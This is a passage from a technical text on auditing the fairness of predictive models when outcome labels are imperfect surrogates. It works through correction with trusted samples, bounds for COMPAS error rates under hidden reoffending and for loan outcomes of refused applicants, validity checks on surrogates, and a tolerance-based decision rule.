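If ordinary reviewers label the trusted sample, their mistakes carry over into the corrected result. Chew and Williams deal with this by correcting twice. An adjudicator checks a random part of the reviewed sample, and the auditor uses those cases to correct the reviewers' labels. The auditor then uses the corrected sample to correct the surrogate.

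In the earlier example, reviewers labelled 22% of the trusted sample positive, and the estimate for all cases was 24%. Suppose an adjudicator rechecks a random fifth of that sample and labels 27% of those cases positive, where the reviewers had labelled 22% positive. The reviewers' positive rate is five points too low, so the final estimate rises to 29%.

Chew and Williams simulated studies with two reviewers per case. When they treated the reviewers' majority vote as correct, the 95% intervals for a regression coefficient contained the true value 0% of the time in all three scenarios. The reviewers tended to misjudge the same difficult cases, so voting did not remove their errors. With the double correction, the intervals contained the true value 94% to 96% of the time.

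A simpler approach is to use only the cases the adjudicator saw. In two scenarios, the double correction had a typical error 10% to 17% smaller than this approach, because the reviewers' labels still contained useful information. In the third, where the reviewers were unreliable and the adjudicator saw few cases, the double correction gave almost no improvement.

The method can be valid even if the reviewers are biased and copy each other's mistakes. But the adjudicator must apply the target standard correctly, and the auditor must know how likely each case was to be reviewed and adjudicated.

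### Several imperfect labels and no trusted ones

Sometimes an auditor has several imperfect labels for each case and nobody who can give a better one. The auditor can then estimate how accurate the labels are from the pattern of agreement between them, if their errors are independent.

In the simplest case, each of three labellers is right with the same probability a, whether the case is positive or negative. Two of them agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is a² + (1 − a)². If every pair agrees on 82% of cases, a must be 90% or 10%. If the auditor assumes that the labellers are better than chance, a is 90%, and the auditor can then use the Rogan–Gladen formula.

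The general case has seven unknowns: the base rate, three sensitivities and three specificities. Three yes-or-no labels can form eight patterns, whose frequencies add up to 100%, so the data provide seven independent numbers. These are just enough to solve for the unknowns, with none left over to test the independence assumption. Four labels provide 15 numbers for nine unknowns, and the auditor can use the extra six to check whether the data contradict the assumption.

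Shared mistakes make the labels seem more accurate than they are. Suppose each labeller is still right 90% of the time, but half of each one's mistakes are on cases that all three get wrong. Each pair now agrees on about 90.5% of cases, and the same calculation gives an accuracy of 95%.

Egami and Shin (2026), in *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels*, relax the independence assumption by requiring models' errors to be independent only among cases with the same true label and the same recorded features, such as a text's length and difficulty. A fairness auditor would include the person's group and the policy's decision among those features. Egami and Shin also recommend using models from different families, and combining models that probably share errors into one source, provided at least three independent sources remain.

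They tested the method on 1,412 online complaints in China, using labels from GPT-4.1, GPT-4 and Llama-4. They asked whether complaints about wrongdoing by prefecture officials were less likely to be reported to higher authorities. Across 500 resamples of the data, they counted how often each method's 95% interval contained the result from the full set of expert labels.

| Labels used | Coverage |
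|---|---|
| One language model, uncorrected | 15% to 57% |
| Three language models, corrected with no expert labels | 86% |
| Language models and 500 expert labels, with design-based supervised learning | 98% |

The method removed much of the error without any expert labels, but its intervals were still too narrow. The independence assumption probably did not hold exactly, especially since two of the three models came from the same company. Hossain and colleagues found that even models from different companies can share errors.

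Egami and Shin therefore recommend collecting some trusted labels when there is serious doubt that the labellers' errors are independent. The auditor can use the three-label estimate as the prediction in design-based supervised learning, which makes the result valid even if the labellers share mistakes. The trusted cases also help detect shared mistakes. Three independent labellers with 90% accuracy would all be wrong on about one case in 1,000, so finding two or three such cases among 100 trusted cases would be strong evidence that their errors are not independent.

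## Bounding the results when the surrogate's errors are unknown

The corrections in the previous section need trusted labels, error rates from another study, or several labels with independent errors. An auditor who has none of these can report bounds, the range of values that the data and the stated assumptions allow. The auditor assumes a limit on how wrong the surrogate could be, then finds the highest and lowest values of the metric that errors within that limit could produce. Bounds are more honest than a single figure corrected with guessed error rates, which would look exact but depend entirely on the guess.

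### Offenders whom the police never caught

COMPAS is a commercial score that American courts use to predict reoffending. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica reported that the score's false positive rate was much higher for Black defendants than for white defendants, and that its false negative rate (the share of truly positive cases that it marks negative) was much lower. Critics replied that unequal error rates do not prove bias, and pointed out that Black and white defendants rated high-risk were about equally likely to be re-arrested.

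Both sides used re-arrest as the label. Fogliato and colleagues examined how their conclusions would change if some white defendants had reoffended without being caught. Let a, b, c and d be the shares of white defendants in the four cells of the observed table:

| | Rated low risk | Rated high risk |
|---|---|---|
| Not re-arrested | a | b |
| Re-arrested | c | d |

Suppose a share h of all white defendants are hidden reoffenders. Of these, h_L were rated low risk and h_H high risk, so h = h_L + h_H. Moving them to the correct row gives the adjusted table:

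| | Rated low risk | Rated high risk |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend | a − h_L | b − h_H |
| Reoffended | c + h_L | d + h_H |

The true rates follow directly:

False positive rate = (b − h_H) / (a + b − h)

False negative rate = (c + h_L) / (c + d + h)

Precision = (d + h_H) / (b + d)

The auditor does not know how the hidden reoffenders divide between the columns. As long as h is no larger than a or b, the extremes occur when all of them are in one column:

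| Metric | Lowest value | Highest value |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | (b − h) / (a + b − h) | b / (a + b − h) |
| False negative rate | c / (c + d + h) | (c + h) / (c + d + h) |
| Precision | d / (b + d) | (d + h) / (b + d) |

In ProPublica's data, about 39% of white defendants and 51% of Black defendants were re-arrested within two years. The observed false positive and false negative rates for white defendants were 0.23 and 0.48. For 1,000 white defendants, these rates give a = 470, b = 140, c = 187 and d = 203. Fogliato and colleagues set h at 0.12, or 120 people, which raises the white reoffending rate to 51%, the same as the Black re-arrest rate.

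| Hidden reoffenders rated high risk | False positive rate | False negative rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the 120 | 29% | 60% | 59% |
| 28, the same share as among people not re-arrested | 23% | 55% | 67% |
| 62, the same share as among people re-arrested | 16% | 48% | 77% |
| All 120 | 4% | 37% | 94% |
| *Black defendants, as observed* | *45%* | *28%* | *63%* |

The ranges for white defendants are wide, but neither range of error rates reaches the figure for Black defendants. Both gaps remain even though the two groups reoffend equally often here, which counts against the popular explanation that unequal rates of reoffending cause the unequal error rates.

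The table also shows that allowing for hidden reoffenders cannot shrink both gaps at once. The white false positive rate rises towards the Black rate only if COMPAS rated fewer than 23% of the hidden reoffenders as high risk, while the white false negative rate falls towards the Black rate only if that share was more than 52%. Fogliato and colleagues prove that this kind of conflict arises for any number of hidden reoffenders, as long as the observed false positive and false negative rates add up to less than 1.

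### False arrests and hidden reoffenders in both groups

These bounds assume that the surrogate's errors are one-sided, meaning that everyone the police re-arrested had reoffended. Fogliato and colleagues call this assumption implausible but adopt it to keep the formulas simple. Suppose that 20 of the 390 re-arrested white defendants had not reoffended. We would then move those 20 up a row in the table, again in whichever column gives the most extreme result.

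| Metric for white defendants | One-sided errors | With 20 false arrests |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 4% to 29% | 4% to 31% |
| False negative rate | 37% to 60% | 34% to 63% |
| Precision | 59% to 94% | 53% to 94% |

The error-rate gaps remain when false arrests are possible, but the precision range widens and can include values below the measured figure. With one-sided errors, true precision cannot be lower than that figure.

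We have also assumed that the police caught every Black reoffender. If 50 of every 1,000 Black defendants were hidden reoffenders too, their false positive rate could be anywhere from 39% to 50% and their false negative rate from 26% to 34%. Neither range overlaps with the corresponding range for white defendants under one-sided errors, but the false negative ranges are now less than three percentage points apart.

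### Breakdown values

The auditor can also turn the question round and ask how many hidden reoffenders it would take to overturn each conclusion. The answer is a breakdown value, the smallest departure from an assumption that would change the audit's conclusion. With one-sided errors and complete labels for Black defendants, the formulas give very different values for the three COMPAS comparisons:

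| Observed conclusion | Hidden white reoffenders per 1,000 needed to overturn it |
|---|---|
| Precision is lower for white defendants | 13, all rated high risk |
| The false positive rate is lower for white defendants | About 300, all rated low risk |
| The false negative rate is higher for white defendants | No number is enough |

The last result holds because only 140 of the 1,000 white defendants were rated high risk and not re-arrested. Even if all 140 had reoffended, the false negative rate would be 187/530 = 35%, still above 28%. The second conclusion is almost as safe, since 300 hidden reoffenders would mean that 69% of white defendants reoffended.

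The defence of COMPAS was more fragile. It rested partly on calibration, meaning that people with the same score were re-arrested at about the same rate whatever their race. COMPAS passed a standard statistical test of this, but Fogliato and colleagues found that it would fail if just 20 white defendants with a score of 8 out of 10 had reoffended without being re-arrested.

Hidden offending can also explain an apparent bias. The researchers built a risk score from Pennsylvania sentencing records, and it seemed to overestimate the risk of white offenders. The score could be well calibrated if 1,001 of the 31,607 white offenders had reoffended without being caught. Those 1,001 would be only about 7% of all white reoffenders, caught or not.

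### Bounding the outcomes of refused applicants

Hidden reoffenders have a wrong label, while refused loan applicants have no label at all. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, provide bounds for this second problem. They use a single function to describe how refused applicants differ from approved ones with the same recorded characteristics x:

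δ(x) = P(Y* = 1 | refused, x) − P(Y* = 1 | approved, x)

If Y* = 1 means that the applicant would default on the loan, δ(x) is the extra risk among refused applicants that the file does not explain. Nobody can calculate it, so the auditor sets a lower and an upper limit. Setting both to zero assumes that there is no unobserved confounding. The widest possible limits let every refused applicant default or none of them. The risk among all applicants with characteristics x is then:

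P(Y* = 1 | x) = P(Y* = 1 | approved, x) + P(refused | x) × δ(x)

Suppose a lender approves 70% of applicants, and 10% of those default. If refused applicants would default at between one and two times that rate, δ is between 0 and 10 percentage points. The overall default rate is then between 10% and 10% + 0.3 × 10% = 13%.

A true positive rate is harder to bound because the missing outcomes affect both its numerator and its denominator. Suppose the lender's 1,000 applicants have two kinds of file, and a credit score flags one kind as high risk.

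| | Approved | Defaulted | Refused | Would default if approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 140 | 35 | 60 | 15 to 30 |
| Not flagged | 560 | 35 | 240 | 15 to 30 |

If the default rate among refused applicants is at the bottom of its range for both kinds, or at the top for both, the true positive rate is 50%. It is lowest, at 50/115 = 43%, when the refused include 15 flagged and 30 unflagged defaulters, and highest, at 65/115 = 57%, when they include 30 flagged and 15 unflagged. Trying only the most optimistic and most pessimistic assumptions about default would therefore give 50% both times and miss the range from 43% to 57%. When there are thousands of kinds of file, a computer can find the extremes with linear-fractional programming, a standard technique.

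### Three ways to set the limits

The simplest limits are multiples of the observed rate, as in the example. The auditor assumes that refused applicants default at between Γ_low and Γ_high times the rate of similar approved applicants. The limits therefore vary with the kind of file. With multiples of 1 and 2, refused applicants could have a default rate of 2% to 4% where similar approved applicants default 2% of the time, and 20% to 40% where the approved rate is 20%.

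The second way uses a proxy outcome that exists for everybody, such as whether the applicant defaulted on a credit card from another company. If Ỹ is the proxy, the assumption is:

P(Y* = Ỹ | refused, x) = P(Y* = Ỹ | approved, x)

The assumption is that, among people with the same recorded characteristics, the proxy matches the true outcome equally often for refused and approved applicants. If g is that rate of agreement and m is the share of refused applicants with a positive proxy, the true default rate among refused applicants is between |1 − g − m| and 1 − |g − m|.

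Suppose the proxy matches the outcome for 90% of approved applicants, and 15% of refused applicants defaulted on a card. If the proxy is equally accurate for refused applicants, it is wrong about 10% of them. If everyone in that 10% defaulted on the card but would repay the loan, the true loan default rate among refused applicants is 5%. If they all paid the card but would default on the loan, it is 25%. The default rate across all applicants is therefore between 8.5% and 14.5%.

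This assumption is easy to confuse with equal sensitivity and specificity across groups. Suppose the proxy detects 50% of defaulters and correctly clears 95% of the others, in both groups. It agrees with the truth for 90.5% of approved applicants if 10% of them default, but for only 86% of refused applicants if 20% of them would. The assumption fails despite the equal error rates because the refused group has a larger share of defaulters, whom the proxy misclassifies more often than it does other applicants.

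The third way uses an instrument, such as the random assignment of applicants to loan officers. Suppose officer 1 approves 90% of applicants, and 12% of those default. The default rate among all of this officer's applicants is at least 10.8%, if every refused applicant would have repaid, and at most 20.8%, if none would have. Officer 2 approves 80%, and 15% of those default, which gives a range of 12% to 32%. Because both officers see a similar mix of applicants, the true rate must be in both ranges, so it is between 12% and 20.8%.

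This calculation makes no assumption about what happens beyond the most lenient decision maker, unlike the method that extends the trend across judges to full release. It also allows officers to differ in skill, as officer 2's poor results suggest they do. But, as with judges, officers must affect the outcome only through their decisions, and not, for example, by setting different interest rates. Each officer also needs many cases, because taking the highest lower limit and the lowest upper limit tends to select chance errors that make the range too narrow.

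### Credit scores at an Australian bank

Rambachan and colleagues applied the first approach to 372,346 personal loan applications at Commonwealth Bank of Australia from 2017 to 2019. About a third became loans, and 2% of those defaulted within five months. The other applications had no outcome because the bank refused them or the applicant turned down the offer.

The researchers trained a credit score on the funded loans and compared its accuracy for applicants above and below the median income. They measured accuracy by mean squared error, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual outcome. The naive comparison assumes that unfunded applicants default as often as similar funded ones. It gave an error of 0.169 for lower-income applicants and 0.136 for higher-income ones, so the score's error appeared about 24% higher for the lower-income group.

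They then allowed unfunded applicants to default at up to Γ times the rate of similar funded ones. The two groups' ranges first overlapped when Γ reached 1.69, which is the breakdown value for the gap. The gap could be an artefact of missing outcomes only if at least some unfunded applicants are 1.69 times as likely to default as similar funded ones.

Even at a multiple of 1.69, the gap could disappear only if the hidden extra risk is mainly among higher-income applicants, which would raise their error while leaving the other group's error low. If unfunded applicants in both groups were riskier than their files suggest to the same degree, the gap would probably remain even at a larger multiple.

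The researchers fixed the lower limit at 1, which assumes that unfunded applicants are never safer than similar funded ones. That is reasonable for people the bank refused, but it may not hold for applicants who decline the loan after getting an offer from a competitor, which is the paper's own example of confounding. Competitors may make their best offers to safe borrowers. A lower limit below 1 would widen both ranges and could reduce the breakdown value.

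The result also depends on the metric. Mean squared error can differ between groups because defaults are more common in one of them, even if the score separates defaulters from non-defaulters equally well in both. The AUC measures this separation as the chance that a randomly chosen defaulter has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-defaulter. In the naive comparison, the AUC was 0.616 for lower-income applicants and 0.603 for higher-income applicants, a small difference in the opposite direction. With Γ at only 1.25, the ranges were 0.581 to 0.654 and 0.567 to 0.653, so the data could not show which group the score ranked better.

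### Choosing and defending a limit

A breakdown value of 1.69 is reassuring only if a multiple that large is implausible. One way to judge this is to compare the hidden factor with recorded characteristics. *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release* (2026) removes each recorded characteristic in turn, re-estimates the model and measures how much that characteristic mattered. It recommends using the strongest one as the benchmark, because a hidden factor stronger than only the weak predictors may not be extreme. *Nonparametric Sensitivity Analysis for Unobserved Confounding with Survival Outcomes* (2025) makes a similar comparison with chosen sets of characteristics, such as those experts expect to resemble the missing ones.

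A lender's auditor could adapt this by pretending that credit history was missing. The auditor would match refused and approved applicants on everything else, then compare the default rates that a model using credit history predicts for the two groups. If the refused applicants' rate is 1.3 times as high, a hidden factor as important as credit history would produce a multiple of about 1.3. A hidden factor would have to be considerably stronger than credit history to reach a breakdown value of 1.69.

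This comparison supports a judgement but does not prove it, because hidden factors may be stronger than recorded ones. A loan officer who interviews applicants may learn more from the conversation than from the file. The auditor should also look for outside evidence, such as default rates from a period when the lender approved more people. Surveys in which people report their own crimes can provide evidence of hidden offending. In the COMPAS example, if 120 of 510 white reoffenders were hidden, the police would have missed about 24% of white reoffenders and no Black ones. The auditor could compare that difference with survey evidence.

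Some methods instead assume a limit on how strongly a hidden factor influenced the past decision. Rambachan and colleagues show that several popular versions imply limits on the multiple, so an auditor can translate between them. They prefer to state the assumption in terms of outcomes, because what influenced a judge or an applicant is hard to reason about. A lender's staff may have a view on whether refused applicants are twice as risky as they look on paper, but few could say how much an unrecorded fact changed the odds of approval.

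Whichever form the auditor uses, it is best to fix the limits before calculating the results. Otherwise it is tempting to widen or narrow them to get a preferred result, since a gap that appears under narrow limits can disappear under wider ones.

### Bounds on a gap

A fairness audit usually needs a range for the difference between two groups. Subtracting the ends of one group's range from the opposite ends of the other's gives a range that certainly contains the true gap but may be much too wide.

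Suppose a lender approves 70% of applicants in each of two groups. Among those approved, 10% default in group A and 12% in group B. If refused applicants default at one to two times the approved rate, the overall default rate is 10% to 13% in group A and 12% to 15.6% in group B. Group B's rate minus group A's is therefore between −1 and 5.6 percentage points. The gap is −1 only if refused applicants are twice as risky as approved ones in group A and equally risky in group B. If the auditor has good reason to think that the multiple is the same in both groups, the gap is between 2 and 2.6 points, so group B has the higher default rate.

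The same problem arises with metrics that combine two others, such as average odds, the mean of the gaps in true and false positive rates. With 120 hidden reoffenders, average odds is always between 24 and 25 points, with the higher rates for Black defendants, but combining the separate COMPAS ranges would put it between 13 and 37. The true range is narrower because each hidden reoffender rated high risk lowers the white false positive rate and raises the white true positive rate by almost the same amount, so the two changes nearly cancel.

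The auditor should therefore calculate the gap itself for every allowed arrangement of errors, then report the smallest and largest gaps. Rambachan and colleagues give exact formulas for gaps in average error, such as mean squared error. For gaps in true positive rates, they subtract one group's range from the other's and acknowledge that the resulting range may be wider than necessary. Even if a range calculated this way includes zero, a zero gap may still be impossible.

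*Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) calculates bounds for a different kind of fairness measure, which concerns how a person's score would change if their race, age or sex were different. It also uses COMPAS as its example.

### When the range includes zero

If a gap could be anywhere from −1 to 5.6 points, the auditor should report that its direction is unknown because outcomes are missing. Reporting "no evidence of bias" would lead readers to think the policy is fair, when the data are equally compatible with a gap of more than five points.

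It helps to decide beforehand how large a gap would matter. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) distinguishes between certifying that a policy exceeds such a tolerance, which calls for strict control of false accusations, and screening for possible violations, which calls for sensitivity. The paper deals with random variation, but the distinction is useful for bounds as well. With a tolerance of 3 points, an auditor could report:

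| Possible gap, in points | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| 4 to 9 | The gap exceeds the tolerance, whatever the missing outcomes are within the stated limits |
| 1 to 6 | Group B has the higher rate, but the gap may be within the tolerance |
| −1 to 2 | The gap is within the tolerance, though its direction is unknown |
| −1 to 5.6 | Neither the direction nor whether the gap exceeds the tolerance is settled |

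The last result would justify further investigation but not certifying a violation. The report should also give the breakdown value and name the data that would settle the question. Because the ends of the range are estimated from a sample, the auditor should extend each end to allow for random variation before choosing a row.

### Are wide bounds useless?

Some bounds are too wide to support any conclusion. The AUC of COMPAS was about 0.69 for white defendants when measured against re-arrest. Fogliato and colleagues found that with 12% hidden reoffenders, the AUC could be anywhere from 0.51, barely better than guessing, to 0.84. They point out that these extremes are unlikely because the hidden reoffenders would all need to have the lowest scores or all have the highest. In their simulations, hidden reoffenders were spread across the scores.

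But a single figure is no more informative if it depends on an assumption that nobody has defended. Listing the results under different assumptions shows how much each one contributes. For the lender that approves 70% of applicants:

| Assumption about refused applicants | Overall default rate |
|---|---|
| None | 7% to 37% |
| The credit card proxy agrees with the truth as often as for approved applicants | 8.5% to 14.5% |
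| They default at one to two times the rate of approved applicants | 10% to 13% |
| They default at the same rate as approved applicants | 10% |

A reader who rejects the last assumption can still use the other rows. A wide range can also be enough to answer the question. For example, a range of 4% to 29% for the COMPAS false positive rate still excludes the 45% rate for Black defendants.

The stronger worry is that an organisation could exploit wide bounds by insisting on limits so generous that no gap could be established. The breakdown value makes this harder, because the organisation would have to defend a specific claim about its refused applicants. It could also test that claim by approving some of them by lottery. If the lender approved 100 this way and 15 defaulted, the 95% confidence interval for the refused group's default rate would be about 8% to 22%. The overall default rate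 would then be between 9.4% and 13.6%.

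## Testing a surrogate and deciding what the audit may conclude

Corrections and bounds both depend on claims about the surrogate, such as how often it is wrong and for whom. An auditor can test many of these claims before drawing a conclusion. The checks below start with those that need little more than documents and existing data. Each can expose a particular kind of failure, but a surrogate that passes them all may still have a fault.

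### Independence from the audited model

The auditor first traces how the developers built the policy and where the surrogate labels came from. If both relied on the same training data, language model or records, the auditor has reason to expect shared mistakes.

In *False Confidence*, Juni, Feragen and Parikh (2026) measured how surrogate labels affect an audit of a model that outlines vertebrae and discs in MRI scans of the neck. Medical datasets often combine a few outlines approved by experts with many drawn by another model. The researchers scored the same predictions for 76 scans against both kinds of outline.

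| | Expert outlines | Outlines from a related model |
|---|---|---|
| Average overlap with the predictions (maximum 100) | 89.7 | 97.3 |
| Largest gap between age groups | 2.7 | 0.6 |
| Standard deviation within groups | 5.8 | 1.4 |
| Statistically significant tests, out of 63 | 0 | 11 |

The related model had learned from some of the same expert outlines as the audited model, so the two tended to make the same mistakes. Their agreement varied so little that a tiny age gap became statistically significant, even though it was smaller than the gap measured against the experts. Juni and colleagues therefore take it as a warning that the surrogate is too close to the model if scores against the surrogate are both much higher and much less varied than scores against expert labels. An auditor needs at least some expert labels to make this comparison.

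The connection can also be accidental. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) describes how the signal from a language-model evaluator can leak into the systems it evaluates, for example through their training data. It suggests also ranking the systems by human judgement, to see whether those that might have been exposed do worse in that ranking.

Separate origins do not guarantee independent errors. As earlier sections described, language models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

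### Agreement with other surrogates

A measure has convergent validity if it agrees with other measures of the same thing. To test this, the auditor builds a second surrogate from a different source and runs the audit with each. The auditor compares the audits' conclusions as well as the labels, because two surrogates can agree on most cases and still lead to different conclusions.

In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), non-experts labelled medical images with and without help from an AI model. The help produced a statistically significant improvement in accuracy when judged against the dataset's original labels, but the improvement was small and not significant when the same data were judged against a panel of independent radiologists. The original labels were contested, but the difference probably did not come from errors they shared with the model, because the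 model did not favour the original label on images where the panel disputed it.

When two surrogates lead to different conclusions, at least one must be misleading. Agreement is weaker evidence that both are sound, because they may share a fault. *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025) uses language models to rate how exposed different jobs are to AI, then compares the ratings with workers' reports of using it. The ratings and the reports may reflect the same public account of which jobs are exposed. If so, that would explain part of their agreement, and adding more raters would neither reveal the problem nor average it away.

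### Recovering known answers

An auditor who has the real outcomes for part of the data can hide them, construct the surrogate without them, and compare the resulting audit with one that uses the real outcomes. The comparison should cover the metrics the audit will report. The Starbucks study had oracle labels but compared profits rather than fairness metrics.

If no real outcomes exist, the auditor can test the surrogate on semi-synthetic data, which combines real people's files with simulated outcomes. The auditor first simulates a policy with equal true positive rates in both groups, then one with a gap of, say, 10 points. A usable surrogate should show little or no gap in the first case and a gap of roughly 10 points in the second.

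A surrogate that performs well on cases with real outcomes may perform worse on cases without them, because the two groups may differ, as approved loan applicants differ from refused ones. Simulated outcomes follow rules the auditor wrote, so testing against them cannot show whether those rules are realistic.

A small test can also be inconclusive. *Auditing Proxy-Based Validation Across Text Spans* (2026) measures how well a score ranks cases by AUC, where 0.5 is no better than chance. It classifies a score as useless only if the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between 0.45 and 0.55. An interval from 0.40 to 0.60 is inconclusive even though it includes 0.5, because the score could still be somewhat informative in either direction. If the whole interval is below 0.5, the score ranks cases in the wrong order.

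### Error rates, negative controls and stability

With a trusted sample, the auditor can compare the surrogate's mistakes by group and by the policy's decision. This is the most direct check for differential error, but it needs more labels than an auditor might expect. Suppose experts label 400 cases and 40 are positive. Dividing those 40 between two groups and two decisions leaves about 10 in each category. If the surrogate misses one of 10 in one category and four of 10 in another, the difference could easily be due to chance. Failing to find differential error in a sample this small is therefore only weak evidence that there is none.

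A negative control is a test on a case where there is known to be no effect or difference to find. Coston gives the example of researchers studying a new law who also look for apparent effects before it came into force. If they find any, something other than the law is responsible. In an audit, a policy that selects people by lottery is a good negative control, because its true and false positive rates should be equal apart from chance. The uplift labels failed this test because they gave rates that differed by more than chance would explain.

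The auditor has to construct the labels after the lottery. If the auditor instead shuffled the policy's decisions once the labels existed, almost any surrogate would pass, because shuffling breaks the link between decision and label that the test is meant to detect.

The last check is whether the conclusion holds under reasonable changes to the surrogate, such as a different cutoff, prompt, time window or set of weights. The auditor should choose the alternatives in advance and report every result. If the conclusion changes, the auditor needs a reason other than the result to prefer one version. This check cannot detect a mistake that every version shares. For example, when cost stands in for medical need, moving the cutoff for "high cost" would still miss sick patients who never see a doctor.

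### Coston's falsification test

Besides checking the surrogate, an auditor should ask whether the audited model predicts something it shouldn't. For example, a tool for diagnosing depression may instead detect anxiety, which often occurs alongside it. A measure has discriminant validity if it can be distinguished from related concepts it isn't meant to capture.

Coston's 2026 test compares two kinds of outcome, permissible and impermissible proxies. A permissible proxy is a reasonable surrogate for the ideal label, as grades are for success at law school. An impermissible proxy is something the model should not predict, either for ethical reasons, as with race, or because it is the wrong condition.

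1. Using a separate part of the data, convert the model's score into a probability for each outcome. This step, known as Platt scaling, fits a logistic curve that relates the score to that outcome.
2. For each person in the test data, calculate the loss for each outcome. With log loss, this is −ln(p), where p is the probability given to what actually happened. If p was 80%, the loss is 0.22, and if p was 20%, it is 1.61.
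3. With one permissible proxy, subtract its loss from the impermissible proxy's loss for each person, then test whether the differences tend to be positive.
4. With several, rank each person's losses from lowest to highest and average the impermissible proxy's rank. Compare that average with the averages obtained by repeatedly shuffling each person's losses between outcomes.

If L is the loss, Ỹ the impermissible proxy and Y₁ to Y_M the permissible ones, the hypotheses are:

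H₀: E[L(Ỹ)] ≤ E[L(Yⱼ)] for at least one j

H₁: E[L(Ỹ)] > E[L(Yⱼ)] for every j

The null hypothesis, H₀, is that the model is at fault. Rejecting it is evidence that the model predicts the permissible outcomes better than the impermissible one, and so has discriminant validity with respect to Ỹ. With several proxies, the ranking is less strict than H₁. If the impermissible proxy were the third best predicted of four for everyone, its average rank would be high enough for the model to pass, even though the model predicted one permissible proxy less well.

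A failed test is inconclusive. A faulty model has at most a 5% chance of passing, but the test sets no limit on how often a sound model fails. A sound model may fail because the sample is too small, so Coston recommends collecting more data first. If the model still fails, the next step is to reconsider what it was meant to predict. Adjusting models until one passes would make the test meaningless.

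### The admissions and COMPAS results

Coston tried the test on American law school records. The model used admission test scores and college grades to predict whether a student's first-year grades would be above the median. The permissible proxies were first-year grades, overall law school grades and passing the bar exam.

| Outcome | AUC of the model's score |
|---|---|
| First-year grades | 0.63 |
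| Overall grades | 0.65 |
| Passing the bar exam | 0.76 |
| Gender | 0.50 |
| Race (white or not) | 0.89 |

The model passed for gender, which had the highest loss of the four outcomes for 46% of applicants and the lowest for 2%. It failed for race, which had the lowest loss for 91%. A version trained to hide race failed too. Without the calibration in step 1, both models would have passed for race, because about 93% of applicants were white and a score designed to average around 50% looks like a poor prediction of race even if it separates the groups well.

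Calibration solves that problem but leaves another, as one of Coston's additional tests shows. About 8% of applicants were in the highest income category. The model's score barely predicted which applicants these were (AUC 0.54), yet for 92% of applicants its loss was lower for income than for grades, and the model failed the test.

A model with no information would have done the same. It would give everyone an 8% chance of being in the top category, for a loss of 0.08 on the 92% who were not. For grades, it would give everyone a 50% chance, for a loss of 0.69. It would also predict race with a lower loss than grades for about 93% of applicants.

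The 91% figure is therefore weak evidence against the admissions model, and the AUC of 0.89 is much stronger. The failure of the version trained to hide race is harder to interpret. Its score correlated at 0.10 with race and at 0.14 to 0.21 with the permissible outcomes. Coston takes the failed test as a reason not to trust the correlations, but the base rates could also explain the failure. An auditor could account for the base rates by comparing how much the score improves on a constant guess for each outcome.

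Coston also tested COMPAS, using re-arrest within two years as the permissible proxy and being under 25 and being Black as the impermissible ones. The score failed for age. For race, the p-value was 0.0255, just above the limit of 0.025 used because there were two tests. The AUCs were similar, at 0.70 for re-arrest, 0.69 for age and 0.68 for race. Base rates may again have contributed to the age result, because under-25s were a minority while nearly half of defendants were re-arrested.

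Even a passing result would have shown little about how well COMPAS measures reoffending because, as Coston stresses, re-arrest is a doubtful proxy for it and the data exclude people who stayed in detention.

### What the test means for the choice of surrogate

The test examines what the model predicts, so it does not show whether a surrogate is accurate or whether its errors differ between groups. Suppose an auditor treats a medical school's biased admissions decisions as a permissible proxy. A model that reproduces those decisions may predict them better than it predicts gender, and so pass the test. The auditor therefore has to justify each permissible proxy separately, using the earlier checks.

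If a model predicts race at least as well as it predicts a proposed surrogate, that result can affect the choice of surrogate. The auditor should find out whether the surrogate also tracks race before treating agreement between the model and the surrogate as success. When the surrogate is a score, the auditor can run the same test on it. For instance, a score for medical need should predict later hospital stays better than it predicts the patient's type of insurance.

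### A decision rule

Once the checks are complete, the auditor needs a rule for turning a measured gap into a conclusion. An ordinary significance test is a poor choice because it starts by assuming that there is no gap. With few cases, a large gap can go undetected, and with millions, a trivial one counts as a failure. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) instead starts by assuming that the gap is at least as large as some tolerance, and the model passes only if the data provide enough evidence that the gap is smaller.

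That deals with random variation. To allow for wrong labels as well, the auditor can calculate:

Possible gap = measured gap ± (largest effect of surrogate error + margin for random variation)

As with the bounds in the previous section, the auditor compares this range with a tolerance fixed in advance. If the whole range lies beyond the tolerance, the auditor can conclude that there is a disparity. If the whole range lies within it, the auditor can rule out a disparity larger than the tolerance. Otherwise, the audit is inconclusive.

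The effect of surrogate error is easiest to bound when the metric is the share of wrong decisions. A wrong label can make a correct decision look like an error or the reverse, so if the surrogate mislabels 1% of a group's cases, that group's measured error rate is off by at most one percentage point.

Suppose experts check 300 random cases from group A and find no wrong labels, then check 240 from group B and find one. At 95% confidence, the surrogate mislabels at most about 1% of group A and 2% of group B, so wrong labels can change the gap by up to three percentage points. If the audit covers 10,000 people in each group, random variation adds about one more point. The table applies the rule to three policies with a tolerance of five points.

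| Policy | Error rate in A | Error rate in B | Possible gap, in points | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 20% | 8 to 16 | Disparity shown |
| 2 | 10% | 10.5% | −3.5 to 4.5 | Disparity beyond the tolerance ruled out |
| 3 | 10% | 13% | −1 to 7 | No conclusion |

For policy 1, even the most favourable pattern of wrong labels leaves a gap of eight points. For policy 2, the least favourable pattern leaves less than five. For policy 3, the true gap could be nothing or well beyond the tolerance, and checking more labels is the obvious next step. (Each limit here holds with 95% confidence, so an auditor who wants that confidence in the verdict as a whole must make each of them stricter.)

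Most surrogates are far less accurate than this one. If a surrogate is right for 90% of each group, its errors could change the measured gap by up to 20 points. With a tolerance of five points, the auditor could never rule out a disparity and could show one only if the measured gap were more than 25 points. To conclude more, the auditor has to show that the errors change the gap by less than this worst case, usually by measuring and correcting them with a trusted sample or by justifying a smaller limit on their effect.

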